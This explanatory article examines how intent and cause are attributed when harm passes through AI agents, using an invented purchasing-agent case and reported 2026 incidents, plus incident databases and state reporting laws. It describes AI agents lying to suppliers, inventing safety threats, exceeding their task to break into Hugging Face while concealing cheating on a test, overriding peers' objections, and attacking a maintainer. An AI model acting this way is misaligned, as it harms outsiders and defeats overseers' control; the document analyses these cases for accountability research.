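# Attributing intent and cause when harmful actions pass through autonomous AI agents

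## What is split up when a person delegates a task to an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or spending money. Companies now give these systems work that a clerk or a buyer used to do, and sometimes the work harms an outsider. A court, a prosecutor or the keeper of an incident database then has to establish who did it and in what state of mind. Most of the rules and forms they use are based on a single wrongdoer who wanted something, chose a way to get it and acted. With an AI agent, one party may want the result, several others may give the instructions, and a machine may carry them out. Lawyers use the term "rule of attribution" for a rule that counts one party's act, knowledge or intent as another's, and much of the difficulty lies in deciding which of these rules, if any, fits.

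In an invented case, a manager at a retail chain gives the company's AI purchasing agent a one-sentence instruction on Monday to cut supplier costs by 15% by Friday. A software vendor built the agent on a language model that an AI laboratory trained. The purchasing agent goes through the list of suppliers and hands the talks with a small jam maker to a second AI agent. The second agent writes to the jam maker that the retailer's tests have found glass in its jars, and that the retailer will cancel every order and go to the food regulator unless the price drops 15% by Friday. The retailer had run no tests, and nobody there had thought of going to a regulator. The jam maker signs a deal at the lower price and from then on loses money on every jar.

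No human being asked for that message, wrote it or read it before it went out.

The setting is fairly ordinary, since Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone already use AI to negotiate binding terms with suppliers at scale, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* reported that Walmart, which began years earlier, used a Pactum chatbot to handle talks with 2,000 suppliers at once. The lying is also realistic, at least in simulation. Andon Labs gave three current models $500, a vending machine and a simulated year to make as much money as they could, and all three deceived suppliers (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and presented the results as a former distributor's price list. In another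 run, a supplier matched a quote the model had made up.

Inventing a quote is much less serious than inventing glass. Still, nobody had told these models to lie, and they didn't have to, since GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with the same task, earned more than any of the three and, by Andon Labs' account, never lied. An agent given a target for money or savings can pursue it honestly, and whether it does depends partly on which company's model it uses.

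### Goal, instruction, authority, knowledge, execution

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to these systems fails, defines delegation as the transfer of authority to carry out a task on a user's behalf. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that good delegation also transfers responsibility and accountability, with clear roles and clear intent. Dividing delegation into five parts helps in tracing a harm afterwards. The delegation chain is the sequence of parties and AI agents through which a goal passes before it becomes an action. In the retailer case, the five parts are spread along this chain.

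| Part | Meaning | Who holds it in the retailer case |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | The outcome somebody wants | The manager: 15% off by Friday |
| Instruction | The words that direct the next party or agent in the chain | The vendor (standing instructions inside the product), the manager (one sentence), the purchasing agent (the subtask) |
| Authority | The power to act in another's name | The retailer, which gives some to the manager; the agents use it through the retailer's accounts |
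| Knowledge | The facts that would warn of the harm | The laboratory, the vendor and the manager, each with a different piece |
| Execution | The act that reaches the outside world | The second agent |

The parties also have general names. The laboratory is the developer, which trains the model. The manager is the user, who gives the task. The retailer is the principal, on whose behalf the agents act. A deployer is a party that puts a model to work in a product or process. Both the vendor and the retailer are deployers, because the vendor puts the model into a product and the retailer uses that product in its purchasing. A form with a single box for "deployer" would leave one of them out.

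An instruction can change as it passes from one agent to the next. Suppose the vendor's standing text tells the agent to negotiate firmly and meet deadlines, and the purchasing agent's note to the second agent reads "secure 15% from the jam maker by Friday, using all available leverage". Each step is a fair reading of the one before. Yet no human wrote the instruction closest to the harm, and the manager never typed "all available leverage". Tomašev and colleagues describe the mechanism using the "zone of indifference", a term from the study of organisations for the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without questioning them. In today's AI systems, they write, safety training and system instructions set that range, and a request that breaks no hard rule goes through. In a chain from A to B to C, a small mismatch of intent can then pass all the way to C.

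Authority should shrink, or at least not grow, as a task passes from one party to the next. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) models delegation as a graph in which every link carries goals, context, authority and accountability, and authority must stay contained along every link. The manager had no power to threaten suppliers with made-up safety findings, so she could not delegate that power. The paper also distinguishes behaviour outside the authority a principal granted from behaviour outside the agent's own permitted set. If the vendor never configured a rule against false claims, the threat may have exceeded the authority the retailer granted while staying within the agent's permitted set.

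Knowledge is split up the most. The laboratory may have test results on how its model bargains. The vendor knows that second agents send messages no person reviews. The manager knows the jam maker and knows of no complaint about glass. Together these facts come close to a warning, but each party can truthfully report that it saw nothing alarming. It is harder to say whether an AI agent itself can know anything, but evaluators already need a working test for it. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text available to the model, or if the model's written reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. By that test, the claim about glass is a lie if the jam maker's clean inspection record was in the second agent's files.

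### The guilty act and the guilty mind

Criminal lawyers have long divided a wrong into the actus reus, which is the prohibited act or result, and the mens rea, which is the state of mind the offence requires. *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's practitioner's guide to criminal liability for generative AI, explains that a prosecutor must usually prove both.

Even the act is hard to identify. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for US legislatures, defines an act as a bodily movement, and its "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and associations. The second agent has no body and is none of these. A prosecutor working from the Code therefore has to look for an earlier human movement, either the manager's typing on Monday or an engineer's at the vendor months before. The manager typed a request for lower costs, which is not a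 crime. The Code also allows guilt for an omission, but only where the offence provides for it or another law imposes a duty to act, and it isn't obvious that anybody had a legal duty to read the second agent's mail.

For the mind, the Code has four levels. H2O's *MPC culpability definitions*, a casebook note, ranks them from most to least culpable and adds that the drafters meant them to replace older words with no fixed meaning, such as "maliciously". Applied to the false threat, they come out like this:

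- Purpose: the manager wanted the jam maker to receive a false threat, and sent her sentence in order to bring that about.
- Knowledge: she was practically certain that the agents would send one, whether or not she liked the idea.
- Recklessness: she realised that there was a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it, and went ahead anyway.
- Negligence: the risk never crossed her mind, though a reasonable person in her position would have seen it.

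Recklessness and negligence also require a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave, so a moment's carelessness is not enough even for negligence in this sense.

Prosecutors must prove the required mental state for each material element of the offence. In a delegated case, the manager may have had a purpose as to the price without having any state of mind as to the glass, so "she intended the outcome" is ambiguous unless it is clear which outcome is meant. Where a statute names no mental state, recklessness is enough under the *Model Penal Code*. According to Just Security, US practice more broadly usually requires knowledge or wilfulness for a person who commits the offence directly. A manager who consciously disregarded the risk might therefore be guilty under the first rule but not the second. Looking away may not protect her, though, because under the Code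 a person who is aware of a high probability that a fact exists counts as knowing it, unless she actually believes that it doesn't.

The same instruction can therefore carry different guilt depending on what the person knew about the agent when she gave it. Suppose that in October the same purchasing agent had emailed an invented quote to another supplier, and a colleague had forwarded the email to the manager as a warning. Her instruction on Monday would then look reckless. Without that warning, it looks negligent at most, and perhaps blameless. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) reports 100 simulated licensing negotiations between two AI agents, in which the agents regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that as such evidence accumulates, companies that deploy these agents can less plausibly deny that they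 were aware of the risk. That seems right for a vendor that sells negotiating software. The argument is weaker against the manager, because recklessness depends on what she herself realised, and a published experiment that she never read can show only what she should have realised.

### Four questions that people run together

"Who is responsible for the threat?" combines at least four questions: what caused the harm, who intended it, who is to blame for it, and who must pay or face punishment. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) starts from a similar division, taken from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, with four senses of responsibility: causal, role (the tasks and duties that come with a position), legal liability and moral. That scheme includes intent under liability, as mens rea. For AI agents, intent should be considered separately because it is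 so often the element that is missing.

In the retailer case, the four answers differ. The manager's deadline, the vendor's decision to let messages go out unread, the laboratory's training and the second agent's message were all causes. Porter and colleagues ask only whether something was *a* cause, not which cause was most important. On the facts given, no human intended the threat. In Porter and colleagues' account, a party is to blame only if it caused the harm, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the consequences, and fell short of a standard of care owed to others. The vendor may meet these conditions better than the manager does, even though it never heard of the jam maker. The retailer may well be the party that pays, although as a company it neither wanted the threat nor knew of it.

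People still infer one answer from another. A guide from NHS England tells investigators of patient-safety incidents to avoid the word "cause" because readers take it to imply blame. Porter and colleagues think this worry is overdone, because causation is necessary for blame and liability but never sufficient. However, *What's my role?* (2024), which applies their scheme to safety-critical systems, points out that a party can bear vicarious responsibility without having contributed causally. The standard example is an employer who pays for an employee's wrong, where the employee must still have caused the harm.

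Liability can also fall on the person nearest the harm and be mistaken for a finding about blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company and charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been negligent, as Porter and colleagues accept, but she alone was held criminally liable for an accident that well-documented engineering failures had helped cause. The manager is in a similar position because hers is the only human name in the log for that week.

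The opposite mistake is to conclude that nobody is liable because nobody intended the harm. Ayres and Balkin, in *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that where liability depends on intention, using an AI program might shield its users, because current AI agents don't have intentions in the way humans do. They would hold the people and companies who design, deploy and use these systems to objective standards such as reasonable care. Gervais and Nay reply that the law has always inferred intent from outward conduct and can do the same with AI agents for particular purposes, while the consequences fall on the humans and companies behind the system. The two pairs disagree about whether to call the second agent's behaviour intentional, but neither would excuse the retailer on the ground that a machine wrote the email.

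### Why tools and employees give less trouble

If the manager had used a mail-merge program, she would have written the lie about the glass herself, chosen the addresses and pressed send. The program would have contributed only the execution, and the goal, the instruction and the knowledge would all have been hers. Criminal law has traditionally gone after a technology's operator for this reason. Unlike such a tool, an AI agent chooses the means. Porter and colleagues note that machine-learning systems can reach goals without explicit instructions for getting there, and *Babysitting AI Agents* adds that agents interpret vague requests, which widens their discretion.

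That difference changes how people behave. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a game in which participants saw ten die rolls in private and earned more for reporting higher numbers. When they reported for themselves, about 95% were honest. When they had to give a machine explicit rules for which number to report for each roll, about 75% were. When they only turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them order cheating without spelling it out, about 15% chose full accuracy. That 15% may not carry over to the manager, because lying was the only way to raise profit in the game, whereas she could have reached her target with larger orders or longer contracts. Also, when participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, only about a quarter asked for dishonesty, and the study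 found no evidence that they asked machines for it more often than they asked people.

Managers have long left human employees to choose how to carry out a task. If a junior buyer had invented the glass, the goal and its execution would have been split between two parties in the same way. But the buyer has a mind that the law recognises. A prosecutor can charge him, question him about what the manager said, and treat the manager as an accomplice if she meant him to do it. He may also be the retailer's legal agent, meaning someone who by agreement acts on its behalf and under its control, and courts have settled rules for when the company answers for him. He might also refuse. In the same research, 975 people acted as agents for others, and about half of those instructed to cheat to the full extent refused, although they stood to earn more by complying. The machine agents, which were models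 from 2024 or earlier, overwhelmingly complied, though newer ones may refuse an open order to cheat more often. The second agent in the retailer case never received such an order that it could have refused.

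## Which real incidents show intent and action coming apart?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The incident resembled the retailer's case but was on a much larger scale. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed". The case is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long technical report and let outside researchers read the agents' messages and written reasoning.

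### The test and its instructions

OpenAI set out to measure how well two of its models could attack software, and it switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the results would show their full ability. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and never meant to release. The research model drove most of what followed. The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks written by outside security researchers. In each task, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use it to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation from one another and from the internet.

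*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation group METR with the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reports that each agent was told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other route would count as a failure. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI left the exact prompt out of its technical report. Without the prompt, readers can't tell whether the agents were also told not to enter a stranger's computers, which is a different rule from one about how to pass a test.

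Many of the tasks were also impossible. ExploitGym estimates that in 30 to 40% of them the flaw cannot yield the flag, which was unintended. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another came from those 198. So although the goal looked harmless when OpenAI set it, a good share of the agents had been told to do something impossible. Some of them had budgets large enough to keep trying for days.

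### What the agents did

On the evening of July 8, an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave notes in an internal service that all the agents used, and posted a request for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By July 13, METR counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on this message board. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

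Each agent carried out only part of the break-in. The agent that had opened the board suggested on July 9 that access to Hugging Face might be useful. A different agent obtained access to some user accounts on July 10, and early on July 11 it got Hugging Face's servers to release private files. That afternoon another agent gained deeper control and began to coordinate the rest. More than 90% of the 533 agents already on the board joined in, although many had noted in their reasoning that this was outside their task. They ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, gained administrator-level access, and copied four private code repositories and some private data. They also took over a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company.

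OpenAI and METR give different accounts of why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to cheat by finding the solutions online. METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but not how to make the result look honest. They had read the ExploitGym paper and assumed that a scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. METR's account fits better with OpenAI's own public summary, which reports that many agents kept working on the attack days after they had the right flag. OpenAI's version of the test never ran the check, and breaking into Hugging Face didn't raise the agents' scores.

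The difference matters to anyone recording the incident. According to OpenAI, the harm was a shortcut to the assigned goal. According to METR, it served a different goal that no human had set, which was to hide the cheating, and that goal was based on a mistake.

### Orders from one agent to another

Once the agents could write to each other, they began assigning each other work. One coordinating agent arrived about ten hours after the board opened, took over the notes of an earlier agent with the same task, and sent hundreds of assignments. METR estimates that this agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, with a peak near 20% on July 9. Agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to other agents. In METR's random sample of 30 agent runs, 9 had received work that traced back to this agent.

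Other agents led the break-in at Hugging Face, though this agent sent some assignments for it once it was under way. Most of this agent's assignments concerned ways to make a cheated result look legitimate.

Nobody had given any of these agents authority over the others, but they developed something like a chain of command, with owners, holds and vetoes. In one case, an agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, received none and went ahead. In another, an agent paused after reasoning that Hugging Face was not part of its task and that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". A second agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

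OpenAI lists four patterns that contributed to the incident, including agents adopting goals from one another. One researcher pointed out to METR that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain why they treated a message from an unfamiliar agent as an instruction. METR did not investigate this. If this explanation is right, OpenAI's training months earlier had made the agents ready to follow the other agent's instruction, which was the one closest to the harm.

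Some agents even worked against their own assignments by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own scores, because the results would help the other agents. The goal OpenAI gave these agents can hardly explain what they did, at least directly.

### Who at OpenAI knew what, and when

Most of these dates come from OpenAI's technical report.

- Months before the break-in: two employees emailed top executives to say that they were worried about how the newest models were being monitored during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said no extra security measures followed. The New York Times saw the messages, and its story appears in Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026).
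- Late May: an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw instances of internet access that OpenAI had disallowed.
- June 27: a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.
- July 5 and 6: the agents' traffic had knocked that service out, and responders found signs that an intruder had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages.
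- July 7: OpenAI approved a restart, and its researchers began launching tens of thousands of agents.
- July 11 to 13: the attack on Hugging Face reached its height. OpenAI did not know.
- July 16 and 17: Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident. The next day OpenAI got in touch, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected.
- July 19 to 21: an alert went off about agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems. On July 20 the company connected this with the break-in and told Hugging Face, and on July 21 it told the public.

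By July 7, OpenAI staff already had most of the information needed for a warning. OpenAI explains the restart by saying that the existence of the message board, and the significance of what passed between the agents, "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". This covers only the people in charge of the response and leaves open what research managers or top executives knew. It also fits poorly with the events of June 27, when responders had found a message board and linked it to the same test. Most likely, the staff who saw the board in May and June never made its significance clear to the people who dealt with the outage in July. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how this happened.

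The emails to executives are limited evidence about this incident, because the two employees warned that monitoring was thin, and nothing in the published account suggests that they foresaw agents organising themselves and attacking another company. Still, executives were told of a general worry about the tests, which bears on whether anybody knowingly took a risk. 杨 (2026), in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that according to employees, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. That identifies who held authority over security but doesn't establish that Brockman or Stuckey had heard of the message board. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes every safety report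 seriously.

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### How far the outside investigation reached

Nobody outside OpenAI has published a check of that timeline. METR and Redwood Research agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, nearly all about the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, and how they worked together. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but almost everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, and how OpenAI handled the incident. The investigation therefore didn't cover whether the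 June 27 advice was reasonable, even though the advice fell within the period.

Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and a copy of the main message board, and they spoke in some depth with nine researchers. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems, and they had no access to the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. They estimate that they saw a little over 90% of what the agents on the board did between July 7 and 13. This was far too much for three people to read, so they left much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. That is one reason to treat the finer counts as estimates.

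OpenAI could also remove anything that wasn't already public. It limited the report to thirty verbatim snippets of the agents' reasoning and removed some figures and some context about how it had trained and used the research model. METR says that, apart from the cuts marked in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting outside investigators affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

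This kind of access may be easy to lose. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation and that one, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and it did not connect the dismissals with METR or the incident. Korbak said the company told him, only in conversation, that it dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. The three deny any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR and fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. OpenAI has not published its specific reasons, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

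### Cases where the parts lie elsewhere

In the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic disclosed this in October 2026, in an account of unintended actions that its models had taken on real websites during evaluations and internal use. The tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, which angered the police, who called the delay "unacceptable". This case involves a single agent and very little damage, yet the mental element is harder to attribute than in a break-in, because whether the tip was a lie depends on what its sender knew, and the sender was a model. No one at Anthropic had set out to mislead the police.

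Disclosure was also late when an OpenAI agent breached the data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened in June 2026, but the government heard about it only in September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

The people behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 fully intended the harm, but they misled the AI that carried out most of it. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which used Claude to try to break into about thirty organisations and succeeded in a few. The operators had told Claude that it was working for a security firm on defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with the operators stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. Nearly the reverse happened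 at Hugging Face, where the agents recorded in their reasoning that they were out of bounds and the people who had launched them didn't know. The espionage case is also easier to prosecute, at least once the operators can be found.

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an AI agent. The agent then published a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice. At first nobody could say whose agent it was. Its operator later came forward anonymously and said that the agent had run with little supervision, that nobody had told it to attack Shambaugh, and that the operator had not reviewed the post before it was published. However, in a standing description of the agent's personality, the operator had encouraged it to have strong opinions and told it not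 to back down. Outsiders have no good way to test the operator's account, since someone who had ordered the attack would have reason to tell the same story.

The table compares the four main cases using the parts of delegation from the retailer example. It leaves out authority, which none of the agents had for the harmful act.

| Case | Goal | Instruction | Knowledge | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
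| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI: measure its models' ability to attack software | OpenAI's prompt to use only the intended flaw, then messages from other agents | Scattered among OpenAI staff; leaders of the response missed the significance of the message board | About 700 agents |
| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | Anthropic: an evaluation or internal task | No known instruction to send a tip | Anthropic took two months to detect and report it | One agent |
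| Espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | The operators: break into chosen organisations | The operators, under a false story about defensive tests | The operators knew everything; Anthropic found out later | Claude for 80 to 90% of the work, the operators at key decisions |
| matplotlib post, February 2026 | The operator: contribute code to open-source projects | A standing personality description; by the operator's account, no order to attack | The operator claims not to have reviewed the post beforehand | One agent |

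## What do incident databases and reporting laws record about intent and cause?

To enter a database, those four cases must fit an incident schema, the fixed set of fields and permitted values that a database or law uses to describe an incident. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), from a team led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), provides one schema for intent and cause. It sorts 1,612 risks from 65 earlier classifications by entity, intent and timing. These risks were written statements about what might go wrong, and the team coded each one as its source presented it. Others later used the same three fields for harms that had already happened.

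### The three MIT fields

The entity field records what caused the risk as "human", "AI" or "other". In the version used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, the coder selects the entity that the source presents as the main cause. "AI" means that the risk came from a decision or action of the system. "Human" covers the choice of poor training data, malicious design and improper use. "Other" covers causes that are neither human nor AI, or that are ambiguous. There is no separate value for a harm that a person and an AI agent caused together, so the coder has to pick the more important cause or use "other".

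In the intent field, a risk is "intentional" if it is the expected outcome of pursuing a goal and "unintentional" if it is an unexpected one. "Other" covers risks whose intent is unclear in the source, including those that could arise either way. The definition doesn't specify whose goal counts. In its example of an intentional risk, somebody programmed an AI to deceive, so the goal is the programmer's, but the definition could also cover an AI agent's goal.

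These two values also don't match the levels of guilt in criminal law. The retail manager's case would be "intentional" whether she wanted the false threat to go out or merely knew that it would. If she had consciously taken a substantial risk that it would go out, the case would probably be "unintentional", the same value as for a manager who had no warning.

The timing field separates risks that arise before deployment from those that arise after it. A product counts as deployed once end users, not just developers, are using it. "Other" covers risks that have no clear time or that arise both before and after deployment.

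### What a language model finds in 988 incidents

A language model fills in these fields for the AI Incident Database. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that calls Anthropic's Claude Sonnet twice for each incident. The first call summarises the raw reports and assigns the causal values. The second rates the severity of each kind of harm using only structured facts, because commentary in the reports had contributed to misclassifications. The first call has no such filter, so a story about an AI that "went rogue" could conceivably sway the entity or intent value. The tool saves a short justification for every decision, so readers can trace doubtful ones.

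The table shows the results for 988 incidents next to the shares that Slattery and colleagues found for risks in the literature.

| Field and value | Incidents | Risks in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Entity: AI | 71% (699) | 41% |
| Entity: human | 28% (281) | 39% |
| Entity: other | 1% (8) | 20% |
| Intent: intentional | 42% (416) | 34% |
| Intent: unintentional | 57% (560) | 35% |
| Intent: other | 1% (12) | 31% |
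| Timing: pre-deployment | 2% (22) | 13% |
| Timing: post-deployment | 97% (958) | 62% |
| Timing: other | 1% (8) | 25% |

The "other" category almost disappears when the fields are applied to incidents instead of the literature. Some of the drop must be because reports of real events have more detail than general warnings. But reports often leave motives unclear, so the model seems to have chosen "other" too rarely, in only 12 of 988 cases.

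The totals also imply that at least 127 incidents were marked both "AI" and "intentional", since 416 were marked intentional and only 289 were marked "human" or "other" under entity. Some of these may be scams in which a person used an AI tool and the model that classified the incident labeled the tool as the main cause. Others may be cases where the system itself pursued a harmful goal. The totals don't separate the two kinds, although the first has a human criminal behind it and the second may not.

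In a more recent copy of the data, on the MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker, about half of all incidents are classified as intentional and still only 2% as pre-deployment. Making deepfake videos is now the most common purpose of the AI systems involved, so an increase in deepfake fraud may explain the higher share of intentional incidents.

It is hard to judge how accurate these codings are. Mylius estimates from spot-checks that the severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents, but he gives no such figure for entity or intent. According to the tracker's notes, the tool now agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other. This is less reassuring for fields whose definitions allow two right answers, because experts may often disagree on those fields, and a tool that matches them will disagree just as often.

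Incident counts also depend on whether anyone looks for incidents. According to Faegre Drinker's *AI Briefing*, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and reported that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Without that review, those incidents might never have reached any database.

### How other schemas treat the same two questions

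The AI Incident Database also includes a harm taxonomy from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), from which Mylius took his categories of harm. CSET's coders assess cause by marking whether the harm might not have happened if the technology had acted differently. This lets them count an AI system as one cause among several, which the MIT entity field doesn't allow. They assess intent by recording whether the system's makers designed it to do harm and, if so, whether the resulting harm was the one they intended. This question fits the espionage campaign badly, because the operators wanted every break-in but Anthropic didn't design Claude for break-ins. A coder could truthfully enter "not designed to harm", and could enter the opposite only by treating the operators' whole attack set-up as the system.

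Pittaras and McGregor's Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy is aimed more at engineers. Its annotators record the system's task (its "goal"), the technology it used and the technical failure that explains the harm. They can mark each answer as known or potential, a useful option that the MIT fields lack. But the taxonomy has no field for what any person wanted or knew. It also covers only technical failures, so an executive's decision to rush testing wouldn't appear.

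The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system causes a listed kind of harm, directly or indirectly, through the way people built it, the way they used it or a malfunction. This definition is broad on cause and leaves out intent, so a deepfake scam and a self-driving car crash both qualify. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework turns the definition into 29 criteria, only seven of which are mandatory.

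### The four incidents under the MIT fields

Each of the four incidents can support more than one coding.

| Case | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | AI: the agents chose the target. Human: OpenAI restarted the test after warning signs | Unintentional: OpenAI wanted a measurement. Intentional: the agents broke in to learn how the scorer worked | Pre-deployment: a developer's test, driven mostly by an unreleased model. Other: customers use the second model |
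| Philadelphia tip | AI: the model sent it. Human: Anthropic ran the model with access to real websites | Unintentional: nobody at Anthropic set out to mislead the police. Other: the model's reason is unclear | Post-deployment: the model was a public product. Pre-deployment: only its developer was using it here |
| Espionage campaign | Human: the operators chose the targets and misled the model. AI: it did 80 to 90% of the work | Intentional | Post-deployment |
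| matplotlib post | AI: by the operator's account, nobody ordered the attack. Human: the operator wrote the personality description | Unintentional: the operator wanted code contributions. Intentional: the agent wrote the post to attack Shambaugh | Post-deployment |

The Hugging Face break-in could be coded as "AI, intentional", which describes the agents but not OpenAI, or as "Human, unintentional", which describes OpenAI but not the agents. A coder who takes the entity from the agents and the intent from the company gets "AI, unintentional", the same code as a medical program misreading a scan. All three codings follow the definitions. The rule of coding a case as its source presents it doesn't help much, because the sources differ. OpenAI described actions that no human directed, which suggests "AI", while the New York Times reported that employees' warnings went unheeded, which suggests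 "human".

Of the four cases, only the espionage campaign has a single answer on intent, and even there it is open which entity was the main cause. It was Claude if the main cause is whoever did most of the work, but the operators if it is whoever decided to attack. Most people would surely say it was the operators.

The research model that drove most of the Hugging Face attack had never gone on sale, so the natural value for timing is "pre-deployment". But the definition's example of a pre-deployment risk is a weakness that a coding error leaves in a model, which could cause harm later. The Hugging Face attack harmed an outside company immediately. A researcher who filters the database for "post-deployment" to find harms from AI in use would miss it.

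Such cases will probably become more common. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect the leading developers to be the first to use their own models, which will often be more capable than any on sale and may run with fewer safeguards.

The list of risk types also fits the incident poorly. Slattery and colleagues' current version includes a type for risks from several AI systems acting together, such as cascading failures, but the AI Incident Database's description has an older list without it. A coder could instead choose "cyberattacks", under malicious actors, or "AI pursuing its own goals", under system failures. With either choice, the coder partly decides the question of intent before reaching the intent field.

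### The "critical safety incident" in three state laws

Definitions matter more in a reporting law than in a database, because they determine whether the government learns of an incident at all. The first such law was California's SB 53, set out in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1420* (2026), which contains the act's definitions. Illinois enacted the third, SB 315, in 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as closely tracking the other two. All three apply to "frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. In the retailer case, neither the retailer nor the vendor would have to report anything under these laws unless it also trained models on that scale.

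A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

- Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
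- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of a few listed things, such as carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or evading its developer's or user's control.

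None of the four categories depends on what any human wanted. The fourth depends on the model's purpose, since the deception has to serve to subvert controls. The definition of catastrophic risk covers unsupervised conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Those crimes require a state of mind, so anyone who applies the clause has to imagine a human mind behind the model's act. The threat to the jam maker looks much like extortion, but its scale is far below the threshold.

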